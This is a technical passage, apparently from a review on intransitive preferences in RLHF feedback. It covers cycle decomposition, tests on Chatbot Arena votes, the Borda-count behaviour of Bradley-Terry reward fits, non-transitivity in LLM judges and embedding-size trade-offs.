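This is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly even for large graphs. The fitted differences $s_i-s_j$ are the scalar part of the data. The residual is the cyclic component, and no scalar reward can represent any of it. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds, so the cyclic component's share of the total is well defined. Jiang and colleagues call the split a Hodge decomposition, after a theorem in geometry that separates the downhill part of a flow from the circulating parts.

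In the earlier table, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes, which gives a cycle sum of 0.405. With equal weights, least squares assigns a third of this sum, 0.135, to each pair. The scalar part puts A 0.27 above B and B 0.27 above C, so A is 0.54 above C. The cyclic share is one ninth. For the three groups whose two-to-one majorities form a cycle, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the cyclic share is 100%.

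Jiang and colleagues further divide the cyclic component into contradictions within triangles and contradictions that appear only around longer loops. The longer loops matter when some pairs have no votes. If people have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D, the votes can be contradictory around the loop even though no three items have all been compared with one another. They suggest that when nearly all of the cyclic component is in triangles, the ranking is probably reliable for items far apart in it but not for neighbours. Their example is a panel of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

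### What a cyclic component costs

A percentage share doesn't tell a developer how much worse the reward model's predictions will be. Xing supplies a conversion. Compare the best possible scalar reward with an ideal predictor that knows the true win rate of every pair. The scalar reward's extra cross-entropy loss per comparison is approximately

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{\{i,j\}}\rho_{ij}\,c_{ij}^2$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic component on a pair and $\rho_{ij}$ is the fraction of comparisons that involve that pair. The loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

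The factor of one eighth comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near an even split, an error of $x$ in the log-odds moves the predicted probability by about $x/4$, and an error of $e$ in the probability adds about $2e^2$ nats to the loss, so the added loss is about $2(x/4)^2=x^2/8$. The least-squares fit already gives the scalar reward the scores that make these squared errors as small as possible, and $c_{ij}$ is the error that remains.

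The derivation assumes small log-odds, but the rule remains accurate for larger ones. In the two-thirds table, the cyclic component on each pair is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so the rule predicts a loss of 0.060 nats. The best scalar reward predicts 50% for every pair, and its exact loss is 0.057 nats. For the 60% table, the rule predicts 0.0023 nats and the exact loss is 0.0022 nats.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a lower bound that doesn't require small log-odds. Around a triangle with cycle sum $C$, the errors of any scalar reward must add up to $C$, and the loss is lowest when the error on each pair is roughly $C/3$. They use this to show that the loss is at least $1/18$ of the average of $p(1-p)C^2$ over triples of responses, where $p(1-p)$ is taken from the most lopsided pair in each triangle. The bound applies to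 any reward that never predicts a more lopsided vote than the real one. When every pair is close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$ and a triangle contributes about $C^2/72$, which matches the one-eighth rule applied to an error of $C/3$.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Xing ran the full test in July 2026 on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The public dataset has 57,477 votes comparing answers from 64 language models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. If each model is a point and each pair is a line, the number of independent loops in this connected graph is the number of lines minus the number of points plus one, or 74 − 32 + 1 = 43. The votes around each of these loops could contradict a single reward.

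Xing added half a vote to each side of every pair to keep the log-odds finite, then split the log-odds into the two parts. The cyclic share was 4.2%.

Some of that cycling is certain to be noise, and Xing estimated how much by simulation. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the real votes, then drew new votes from it, with the same number on each pair as in the real data. Any cycling in the simulated votes is due to chance. Over 2,000 repetitions, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and 95% of the simulations stayed below 3.5%. Only about 8 in 1,000 produced a share as high as the real one ($p=0.008$). A likelihood-ratio test gave $p=0.007$.

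On this test, the misfit is real but small. The best scalar fit to the Arena votes loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, which is close to the 0.0038 bits that the one-eighth rule predicts and about as much as the 60% table loses. Much of this loss is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6, where chance alone would give about 43, and the excess corresponds to roughly 0.0013 bits. By the one-eighth rule, this excess implies a typical cyclic component of about 0.085 in log-odds, enough to move the win probability in an evenly matched pair by 2 percentage points. No single triangle stood out once Xing allowed for the number examined, so the evidence for a misfit comes from all the loops together.

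The result also depends on how one treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Christiano and colleagues did in their original work on RLHF, raises the p-value on the same graph to 0.06. Also including pairs with few decisive votes raises it further. Xing attributes this to dilution, since many uninformative votes pull every log-odds towards zero. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends partly on excluding almost a third of the data. The choice of vote threshold matters less. The p-value is 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a minimum of 200.

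The result rejects every scalar score when combined with the logistic curve, although Xing describes it as rejecting every scalar score outright. The misfit is 2 percentage points, which is small enough for the choice of curve to matter. Repeating the simulation with other curves would settle whether it does.

A more serious limitation for reward modelling is that the test compares models, not individual responses. Each win rate pools votes over many prompts. Suppose one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at arithmetic, and the rankings on the three kinds of prompt follow the pattern of the three groups of annotators. The pooled votes would then form a cycle among the models even if everyone agreed about every response. A reward model could still fit such votes, because it takes the prompt as an input and can rank the responses differently on each one. Averaging over prompts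 can also cancel out contradictions between responses to the same prompt. The Arena test therefore shows that human votes at this scale contain detectable cycles, but gives little indication of how often cycles will occur in the comparisons a reward model has to fit.

### Pooling people who disagree

When a test finds cycles, the remedy depends on the cause. One of the best-studied causes is disagreement between people whose own preferences are consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how likely such cycles are. They count only majority cycles, which rule out even a reward that merely ranks the responses.

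They then suppose that each of $m$ labelers has a strict ranking of $n$ responses, and that these rankings are independent draws from one distribution. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three labelers, then

$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants. For a cycle to become nearly certain, the number of responses has to grow. The number of labelers does not, and can stay at three. Dong and colleagues misreport this when they cite the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

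A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Three people can rank three responses in $6^3=216$ ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. We can divide 300 responses into 100 triples with no response in common. If all rankings are equally likely, these triples behave independently, and the chance that none of them cycles is $(17/18)^{100}$, about 0.3%. By the same argument, the chance of a cycle is at least 44% with 30 responses and at least 16% with nine. The real figures are higher because triples that share responses can also cycle.

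Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. A labeler ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The same form of bound holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, so that no response becomes overwhelmingly better than another as more are added. The constants in the bound then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

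The paper concludes that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences, but its assumptions support a weaker conclusion. In the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn labeler ranks $i$ above $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a scalar reward fits the whole population exactly, and the cycles arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of it. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, hiring more labelers makes the cycles go away. When all rankings are equally likely, hiring more labelers leaves the majority cycles in place but shrinks every margin towards an even split. The cycles matter to a developer who only needs to please those particular labelers, but one who treats the labelers as a sample of users should count them as noise, as the simulation in the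 Arena test would. For a cycle to keep clear margins however many labelers are hired, tastes must vary together, like those of the three groups.

### Uneven attention

Uneven attention can produce the 60% table even when annotators agree about everything, as the earlier example showed. Xing treats each comparison $z$ as a channel whose output is the log-odds

$$\ell_z=\eta_z+\beta_z\,\Delta_z^*$$

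where $\Delta_z^*$ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after full deliberation, $\beta_z\ge 0$ is the attention, and $\eta_z$ is the default set by habit.

The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which each unit of information a person gathers before choosing has a cost, so they gather only as much as the decision warrants. Their best strategy makes the choice probability a logistic function of the payoff difference divided by that unit cost. High attention therefore corresponds to a low information cost. Xing uses this result to motivate the channel and does not claim that it holds exactly for real annotators.

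In this model, a vote split close to 50% can mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few people notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both as a small difference in reward. Missing information also makes the votes less useful for deciding which response is better. For a true difference of 1, Xing's lower bound on the number of votes needed to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error is 4 with full attention and 325 with a tenth of the attention.

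We cannot tell from the votes alone whether uneven attention caused a cycle. Xing proves that if the defaults can vary between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of win rates. Even without defaults, unequal attention can make the votes consistent with any set of rewards that ranks the majority's choice higher in each pair. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not resolve this ambiguity.

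Measuring gaze and response times might show whether attention causes cycles in feedback data. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of a choice varied sixfold between participants. Choices also leaned towards the bar that a participant looked at longer, by 0.91 in log-odds for each extra second, though people may look longer at an option because they are about to pick it. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences, so they gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. The experiment makes it plausible that attention varies enough to matter, but judging angles is very different from judging essays,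 and nobody has yet used these measurements to trace cycles in feedback data to attention.

### Telling the causes apart

Order effects alone can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses are equally good, but annotators favour whichever comes first by 0.2 in log-odds. If A always appears before B, B before C and C before A, the cycle sum is 0.6. A single person can also have cyclic preferences without making a mistake. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who judges by several criteria faces the same problem as an electorate. If accuracy, clarity and tone rank the responses in the three orders of the earlier example, and the person picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria, their preferences form a cycle.

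Each cause predicts a different response to a change in how one collects or analyses the votes.

| Cause of the cycle | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Chance | It shrinks as each pair gets more votes |
| Order of presentation | It largely disappears when annotators see every pair in both orders |
| Disagreement between people | It disappears within each person, or each group with similar tastes |
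| Pooling over prompts | It disappears within each prompt |
| Uneven attention | It shrinks when annotators get more time or help on the difficult pairs |
| Several criteria in one person | It persists when the same person judges the same pairs again |
| The wrong curve | It disappears when one fits a different link function |

The Arena votes allow only some of these checks, because each voter contributes a few votes on prompts of their own.

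### Testing single annotators and single responses

A researcher who wants to find cycles in one person's preferences must know how often that person's choice changes when they judge the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants chose between pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

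Disagreement of this size would by itself produce many cycles. If a person has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, two judgments of the same pair agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). If that person judges all three pairs among three responses, the answers will form a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin. Finding cycles in 16% of triples therefore would not show that the person's preferences are cyclic. The calculation assumes the same error rate on every pair, but people make more errors on close pairs, so a proper test would have the same person repeat each judgment.

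Testing at the level of responses requires many votes on several responses to the same prompt. Detecting the 60% table at two standard errors takes about 300 votes on each of the three pairs, though a two-thirds cycle takes only about a dozen per pair. Few datasets are dense enough. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) comes with 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended prompts. For each of 50 prompts, 15 responses each received ratings from 25 people on a scale of 1 to 5. The remaining 12,500 judgments are pairwise comparisons, with several annotators per pair. Comparisons like these could support a test wherever the pairs for a prompt form a loop.

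Dong and colleagues measured the misfit on three sets of human preferences, covering jokes, types of sushi and dialogue responses. They grouped the items by embeddings of increasing detail and fitted one score per group. The part of the loss due to contradictions rose as the embedding became more detailed, because a coarse embedding merges items and averages away the contradictions between them. A finer grouping also leaves fewer votes comparing each pair of groups, which increases the cycling caused by noise. The measurements suggest that a test can miss cycles if it groups items too coarsely, but a simulation like Xing's would be needed to determine how much of the increase reflects real preferences.

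### Datasets in which no cycle can appear

Most preference data cannot be tested this way, because comparisons without a closed loop always fit some reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, but each prompt has responses from only two models, so each prompt's graph is a single line between two responses. Adding similar prompts or collecting more votes on the same pairs would not create a loop.

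A perfect fit to such data is therefore not evidence that people's preferences come from a single reward, because any contradictions would involve comparisons that nobody collected. A reward model gives similar responses similar scores, even across prompts, and may fit badly because of this constraint. But bad fit across prompts could just as well come from a poor embedding, so it can't replace a loop of comparisons as a test for a single reward.

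One annotator's ranking cannot reveal a cycle either, but the pooled votes of several annotators who rank the same responses can.

The smallest design that can reveal cycles has three responses to each prompt and one vote on each of the three pairs, from different annotators. A single cycle could be chance, so the test depends on how often cycles occur across prompts. If the votes are independent and follow a Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the three votes form a cycle is at most one quarter, however good or bad the responses are. For the two-thirds table, the chance is one third. A rate clearly above 25% over many prompts would therefore rule out the Bradley-Terry model. A lower rate would not confirm it, because prompts with an obvious winner produce few cycles and can keep the overall rate low even when other prompts produce many.

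### Intransitivity in AI judges

Language models now do much of this judging in place of people, and developers can afford to ask them about every pair in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by having another model compare their answers. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive.

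| The three models being compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap, then clear gap | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Clear gap, then near tie | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Near tie, then clear gap | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Near tie, then near tie | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, and did worst when the three models were close in quality. Both judges are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiments also provide evidence about the causes.

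The order in which the judge saw the answers was one cause of intransitivity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, swapping the two answers in each comparison changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, averaging over both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44%. But its preferences were still intransitive on some instructions where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step weakened the order effect but increased intransitivity, which also suggests that order was not the only cause.

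Xu and colleagues also averaged the judgments over all instructions and found no majority cycle among the 20 models, though smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers even with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would then predict that it preferred its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Averaging removed the cycles between individual responses, so the small misfit in the Arena votes is not an upper limit on the misfit within a prompt.

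Non-transitivity rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts inconsistent ties as well as cycles, so a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C commits a violation. A judge with a consistent reward would do this if it reported only differences above some threshold. With rewards of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and a threshold of 1, it would tie the first two pairs and prefer A to C. Only the cycles are evidence against a single ranking. The ratio also counts a group of responses as inconsistent if any three of them are, so it tends to rise with the size of the group.

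Later work treats intransitivity in AI judges as an established problem. *ELSPR* (2025) looks for it in the data used to train judge models, where one judge's cyclic preferences would become another's training examples. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which concerns using language models to decide who should get help first, cites evidence that intransitivity is most common between cases of similar quality. Noise could explain this pattern, since a judge that is unsure about close pairs will contradict itself most often on them. The pattern could also arise if a judge applies several criteria, which are more likely to conflict when no response is better on all of them.

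*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for the second kind of explanation. It models a language model's choices as a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, so cycles appear only when the answers are pooled. Researchers usually treat these cycles as noise around one ranking. If the paper is right, a single AI judge can have the same problem as the three groups of annotators, so replacing a diverse panel with one judge would not guarantee feedback that fits a single reward.

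## What a scalar reward model learns from inconsistent feedback

Most preference datasets contain no closed loops of comparisons, so a developer usually fits a reward model without knowing whether any single reward explains the votes. Either way, training lowers the loss and gives every response a score. The developer cannot detect contradictions from the final loss without knowing how low it could have gone. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore does not assume that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. It analyzes which reward a given set of comparisons produces, and treats whether that reward leads to a good policy as a separate question.

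### The fit matches total wins

Xing proves that the average loss has exactly one minimum, apart from an additive constant, when a set of responses to one prompt is linked by comparisons and every win rate is strictly between 0 and 100%. This holds whether or not the votes are consistent. A minimum exists because if the gap between two rewards grew without limit, the model would assign a probability approaching zero to a choice that some annotators made, and the loss would grow without limit too. The minimum is unique because the loss curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all the rewards.

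At the minimum, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. If $p_{ij}$ is the observed rate at which response $i$ beats response $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the fraction of comparisons that involve that pair, this means that for every response $i$

$$\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The left side is the share of all comparisons that response $i$ actually won, and the right side is the share that the model predicts. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total wins. It also matches the results for each pair if the votes are consistent. Otherwise it makes errors on individual pairs, which cancel out for each response.

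When the log-odds are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}$, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\big)=0$$

These are the equations for the weighted least-squares scores that define the scalar part of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit is thus approximately a projection. It picks the set of log-odds closest to the observed ones, among those that some reward could produce, weighting each pair by how often annotators saw it. Xing shows that the error of this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds, since the logistic curve has no quadratic term at its midpoint. The fitted reward omits the cyclic component, and collecting more votes in the same proportions does not recover it.

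### Every majority right and the ranking wrong

Dropping the cyclic component can change more than the sizes of the rewards. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators have no bias towards either response in a pair, but they give the comparison of A with B a fifth of the attention they give B with C, and the comparison of A with C a tenth. Votes like these might arise if B and C were two versions of the same answer, one with a glaring mistake, while A took a different approach that is harder to judge.

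At one scale Xing considers, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majorities are about 60%, 60% and 88%, and all three favour the better response.

The cycle sum is $0.4+2.0-0.4=2.0$. When annotators see the three pairs equally often, least squares subtracts a third of this sum, 0.67, from each step around the loop. The step from A to B falls from 0.4 to −0.27, and the step from B to C falls from 2.0 to 1.33. The loop takes the last pair in reverse, from C to A, so its step starts at −0.4 and falls to −1.07, which puts A 1.07 above C. With C's reward set to 0, the projection gives A a reward of 1.07 and B 1.33.

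The log-odds are not very small, so the projection only roughly approximates the actual fit. Solving the exact equations gives 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. These scores are closer together than the projected ones, but their order is the same.

| Pair | True gap | Observed win rate | Log-odds | Projected gap | Win rate predicted by the exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 0.40 | −0.27 | 47% |
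| B over C | 1 | 88% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 0.40 | 1.07 | 73% |

B gets the highest reward because it has the highest total in the last column. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other responses, for a total of 1.20. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, for a total of $0.40+0.88=1.28$. The fitted rewards have to reproduce these totals, and they can do so only if B's reward is higher than A's. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, training a policy on this reward would divide the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 3.4, although A is the better response and 60% of annotators preferred it to B.

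Statisticians who model sports and animal contests have the same concern. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) argues that fitting a transitive model to intransitive results distorts the recovered ranking, and that the distortion is worst when the data record only who won. Most preference data likewise record only which option was preferred.

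### How the choice of pairs shapes the reward

The weights $\rho_{ij}$ appear in the equations for the reward, so the ranking can depend on how often annotators saw each pair. In a single triangle, each response belongs to two pairs and its weighted errors must cancel, so the weight times the error is the same for all three pairs. If annotators saw one pair four times as often as another, the contradiction causes a quarter as much error in the more frequent pair.

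Suppose the developer collects four comparisons of A with B for every one comparison of each other pair. A–B then gets one ninth of the cycle sum, and the other two pairs get four ninths each. The step from A to B falls by only 0.22, from 0.4 to 0.18, and A now ranks above B. The table gives the rewards of A and B under several sampling plans, with C fixed at 0 and the win rates unchanged.

| Comparisons collected | Projection: A, B | Exact fit: A, B | Top response |
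|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 1.07, 1.33 | 0.98, 1.11 | B |
| A–B four times as often | 1.29, 1.11 | 1.16, 0.93 | A |
| A–C four times as often | 0.62, 1.11 | 0.58, 0.88 | B |
| B–C four times as often | 1.29, 1.78 | 1.28, 1.62 | B |
| A–C never | 2.40, 2.00 | 2.40, 2.00 | A |

In the projection, A overtakes B once annotators see A–B more than twice as often as the other pairs. In the exact fit, 1.43 times as often is enough. In the last row, the comparisons no longer form a loop, so the fit is perfect, and it happens to rank the responses correctly. A developer who judged the five datasets by how closely the fit reproduced the collected votes would choose this dataset as the best, but the reward learned from it predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

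If the votes were consistent, the same reward would fit every pair exactly under any sampling plan that connects the responses, and the weights would affect only how precisely the developer could estimate it. With inconsistent votes, two developers who ask the same people about the same responses can end up with different rankings because one of them collected more comparisons of A with B.

### The Borda count

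The argument from total wins holds for any number of responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the others. The Borda count comes from an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it.

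Their theorem assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often, that the reward can take any value for each response, and that a small penalty on large rewards keeps the solution finite even if some response always wins. The core of the proof is short. With equal sampling, and counting a response as beating itself half the time, the condition for response $i$ is

$$\sum_j p_{ij}=\sum_j\sigma(r_i-r_j)=g(r_i),\qquad g(t)=\sum_j \sigma(t-r_j)$$

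The function $g$ is the same for every response and always increases, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. This remains true with the penalty, which adds another increasing term.

Five annotators with consistent rankings can produce nearly the same votes as Xing's inattentive ones.

| Annotators | Ranking | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C | A | A | B |
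| Two | B, C, A | B | C | B |
| Share for the majority choice | | A, 60% | A, 60% | B, 100% |

A beats both others and is the favourite of three of the five people. Its total is $0.6+0.6=1.2$, but B's is $0.4+1.0=1.4$, so the reward model ranks B first. In Xing's example this order was a mistake, because A was better and people had failed to notice. Here the order is defensible, because nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last, which makes B a reasonable compromise. The reward model cannot distinguish the two situations and ranks B first in both.

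The ranking of A and B also depends on C. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher reward. Adding C and comparing all three pairs gives B the highest reward, even though A still wins 60% of the votes against B. When AI developers collect comparisons, a language model generates the other responses in the set, so changing that language model can reorder the responses that stay.

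Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can exploit this. If two of A's three supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total drops to 1.0 and A ranks first. The annotators would need to guess what else is in the dataset, but a coordinated group with strong views might manage it.

The equivalence fails when pairs are sampled unequally. In the earlier table, collecting four times as many comparisons of A with B put A first, even though B still had the higher Borda count. Real reward models also violate the other assumption, because changing a neural network's score for one response also changes its scores for similar responses. The theorem describes the ranking that minimizes the loss under even sampling, but a trained reward model may not learn that ranking.

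### Percentiles instead of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were using. They show that when each context has its own consistent utility, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by their average utility. A response's Borda count is the mean, across contexts, of its percentile in each context's ranking of all the responses.

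A percentile shows how many responses someone likes less than a given one, but not how much less. Suppose the three supporters of A in the table value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the other two annotators value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. All three pairwise majorities match the order of the averages, but the fit puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist. Xing found a similar reversal by way of attention two and a half years later.

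Sometimes the majority prefers the option with the lower average utility. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units. But mentioning it wins only 20% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward difference of −1.39, so the policy learns to leave it out.

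Whether percentiles are worse than utilities depends on the case. Percentiles don't account for how badly some students need the information, but they also limit how far a few people with extreme views can move the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

No fitting method can recover the average utilities in general, because the comparisons do not contain enough information. They prove that for any method that turns comparisons into a reward, there is some population for which it orders the responses differently from the average utility, even with unlimited data. However, if hidden context only adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, the fit ranks the responses by their average utilities, provided that the noise distribution is not too oddly shaped. Ordinary carelessness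 can produce this kind of noise, but groups with conflicting tastes do not.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the size of the error. The alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone gets a utility equal to the number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population gets twice the number and the other half gets nothing, so the average utility still equals the number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. The alternative at 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count works out to 0.55, the same as that of the alternative at 0.45, so the two would get similar rewards.

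The evidence from real feedback is less direct. In some of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

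| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves falls between the other two on both measures, as expected from an aggregate of two criteria. But the dataset has only two responses per conversation, far from the even sampling of pairs that the theorem requires, so almost any way of averaging the criteria could have produced this pattern.

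They also tried learning a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version of this model, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The model had no labels for the two criteria, so a drop like this could alert a developer to a conflict between them that would not be visible in a scalar model.

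### What the embedding discards and what no scalar can fit

So far we have assumed that each response can have its own reward. In practice, a reward model computes the reward from an embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues, whose lower bound for cycles came up earlier, analyze how this constraint interacts with inconsistent votes.

Let $\bar p$ be the true win rate for a pair of responses, pooled over annotators. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the embedding $\phi$ cannot tell apart from this one. Write $D(a\,\|\,b)$ for the extra loss from predicting $b$ when the true rate is $a$. For any reward $r$ that depends only on the embedding, the excess of its loss over that of a perfect predictor is

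$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The embedding loss is the information that the embedding throws away. The agreement cost is what remains because no scalar reward fits the averaged win rates. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair in a group, so only the group's average matters for the second term.

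Xing's three responses show how the terms change. The table gives the lowest attainable loss, in nats per comparison, for three embeddings of increasing detail.

| Responses the embedding tells apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1223 | 0 | 0.1223 |
| C from the other two | 0.0425 | 0 | 0.0425 |
| All three | 0 | 0.0416 | 0.0416 |

An embedding that merges all three responses predicts 50% for every pair, so the averages agree and the agreement cost is zero. The cost is also zero when the embedding sorts the responses into two groups, because two groups cannot form a loop. The contradiction appears only when the embedding separates all three responses, which raises the agreement cost to 0.0416.

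To bound this cost from below, Dong and colleagues count majority cycles among the averaged win rates. Suppose that in a cycle each majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, and write $\ell_\delta$ for the log-odds of that majority. Then

$$\text{agreement cost}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P^{\delta}$$

where $\bar P^{\delta}$ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form such a cycle, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of $\tilde p_\phi(1-\tilde p_\phi)$ among its pairs. For the earlier cycle with two-thirds majorities, $\delta$ is one sixth and $\ell_\delta$ is 0.69, so a triple of this kind contributes 0.053 nats. That is close to the 0.057 nats that the best scalar reward loses on those votes.

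They also show that if many triples cycle in the full data, the embedding must either preserve a good share of those cycles or average the win rates so badly that the embedding loss is large. They infer a trade-off: more detail reduces the embedding loss but preserves more cycles, so the best embedding often has an intermediate size.

### The experiments on embedding size

Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic votes and three real datasets. The synthetic votes came from several types of annotator, each with a consistent utility made up of a shared ranking, a part that cycles between types, and noise. Each item had a binary code, and an embedding of size $d$ kept the first $d$ digits of that code.

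The real data were the preferences mentioned earlier over jokes (Jester), sushi (Sushi) and AI dialogues (MT-Bench). Dong and colleagues built the win rates for jokes and sushi from individual people's ratings and rankings, so any cycles in those win rates come from pooling different people's preferences. The embeddings came from a standard text-embedding model. As the embedding size grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

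The first two findings follow from the theory, but the third conflicts with a basic fact about nested models. An embedding that only adds detail to a coarser one can express every reward the coarser one can, by giving each small group the score of the larger group that contained it. The predictions and the loss are then identical, so the best attainable total loss cannot rise as the embedding gets richer. The agreement cost may rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls, as in the table above. Something other than the preferences must therefore cause the upturn.

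A restriction on the rewards could make a richer embedding fit worse. The lower bound covers only rewards that never predict a more lopsided vote than the averaged win rates, and this rule can exclude predictions that a coarser embedding allows. Suppose A ties with both B and C, while B beats C 90% of the time. An embedding that separates all three must give them the same reward, because A has to match both B and C. It therefore predicts 50% everywhere and loses 0.123 nats per comparison. An embedding that merges A and B can predict that the group beats C 70% of the time, and loses only 0.068. But the appendix on the experiments describes no such restriction, and each group has a free score.

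Overfitting is another common reason for a larger model to do worse on new votes, but for the real datasets, Dong and colleagues fitted and evaluated their models on the same full data. The argument about nested models applies to the observed win rates as well as to an ideal population, so noisy votes cannot produce an upturn in this setting. The synthetic results are Monte Carlo estimates, which could add some scatter but no systematic rise.

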